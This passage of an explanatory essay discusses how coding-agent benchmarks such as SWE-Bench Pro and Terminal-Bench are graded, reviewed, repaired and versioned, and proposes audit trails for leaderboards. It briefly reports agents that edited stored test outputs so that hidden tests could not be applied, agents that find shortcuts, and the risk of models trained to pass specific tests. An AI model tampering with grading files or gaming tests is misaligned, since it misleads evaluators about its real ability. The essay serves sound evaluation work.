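Because good tests are hard to write, people or language models could grade the code instead. People can notice a missing library or a broken design that no test covers, but their verdicts on patches are inconsistent, as the Google and METR studies showed. They are also slow. At half an hour per patch, grading one system's attempts at 500 tasks would take 250 hours, and each new system would take another 250.

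Model judges are fast and cheap, but their error rates can be high and depend on which system wrote the code.

People and models are probably more useful for reviewing tasks than for grading patches. The 23 engineers who worked on SWE-Bench Pro spent a total of 404 hours, and every later evaluation on the benchmark benefits from their work. A mistake in a test stays in one place, where someone can find and fix it, whereas a judge can make a new mistake on each patch. TestJack and BackendForge both use a model to decide whether a test is fair, and run the test to decide whether the code passes.

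Task reviewers make mistakes too. In *ORCA*, the second annotators agreed with the first on 93.2% of the small tasks and 89.7% of the larger projects before discussing their differences. The BIXBench experts added a formatting rule to one question even though its grader already accepted either format.

Rigid tests work poorly for tasks whose correct answers vary in harmless ways. If the range of valid answers is limited, *OSWorld 2.0* allows more flexible checks or a tightly constrained model judge. Otherwise, it tightens the instructions or removes the task.

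### Repairs after release

Terminal-Bench 2.0 was carefully reviewed before its release, but within months it had more than 50 open user reports of defective tasks. Buchanan and colleagues argue that builders should maintain a benchmark continuously, like any other software. Besides the drift described earlier, stronger agents find valid solutions, or shortcuts, that its builders never considered.

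In 44 runs on SWE-Bench Pro, the harness could not add the hidden tests because the agent had edited stored test outputs that those tests also needed to change. Only real use was likely to reveal this fault. A reference solution or an empty patch would not normally touch those files, so the first two checks would have missed it.

Buchanan and colleagues propose a maintenance process in which one agent gathers user reports, task files and records of past attempts. A second identifies the defect and drafts a repair. A third reruns the reference solution and challenges the diagnosis. The agents can only propose changes, and human maintainers decide whether to accept them. This restriction makes sense because some repairs that people had proposed for Terminal-Bench treated only a symptom, for instance by loosening a text pattern.

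As with SWE-Bench Pro, the price of repairs is that scores from different versions stop being comparable. Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and on the repaired version, 2.1. The rankings were similar (a correlation of 0.958), but individual scores moved by up to 12 points and some agents moved by three places. On average, the results followed the line

new score = 2.1 + 1.04 × old score

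so an agent with 50% on the old version would be expected to get about 54% on the new one. It is tempting to convert old scores this way, but the errors can be large. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 scored more than 7 points above the line, and the two weakest agents lost points. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so repairing them did little for agents that couldn't solve them anyway.

The only reliable way to compare an old system with a new one is to run both on the same version of the benchmark, which is expensive and becomes impossible once a company withdraws the old model. Buchanan and colleagues recommend numbering each release, fixing its contents and publishing every change, so that readers can tell which old scores can't be compared with new ones.

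Without such coordination, a benchmark can end up with several versions. Dan and colleagues describe a separate project, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, that refined 102 tasks at about the same time as they were making their own revision. The two teams used different rules for choosing tasks, checking repairs and restricting internet access. A score on "SWE-Bench Pro" can therefore come from at least three different benchmarks.

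### Audit trails

Ganhotra proposes that nobody should publish a leaderboard without an *audit trail*. Alongside each score, the publisher would report:

- how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed
- which unstated details the tests require
- what the publisher did to prevent leaked answers
- how much uncertainty remains
- a second score on the cleaner tasks, if some are cleaner than others

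As Ganhotra points out, OpenAI published the conclusions of its audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro but not its label for each task. Anyone with those labels and a record of which tasks each system passed could have counted how many of the leading system's 587 passes on SWE-Bench Pro were on broken tasks. Without them, readers can only calculate a minimum, as in the section on scores.

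Ganhotra would hold companies' private benchmarks to the same standard. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5, for example, gave a score of 73.1% on a benchmark called "Expert-SWE (Internal)" without describing its tasks or any checks on them. A company may have good reason to keep the tasks secret, since later models can memorise published ones, but it could still publish the number of tasks, the review procedure and the results of the seven checks.

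Publishing the hidden requirements has a similar drawback. A model trained on a list of the exact names and messages that unfair tests require would pass those tests without being any better at programming. Repairing or removing the tasks before publishing the details would be safer.

To show how often the grader was wrong about real code, the publisher would have to release the submitted patches and the test logs, not only a list of bad tasks. Other researchers could then recheck a sample of passes and failures, and regrade the old patches whenever someone repairs the tests.
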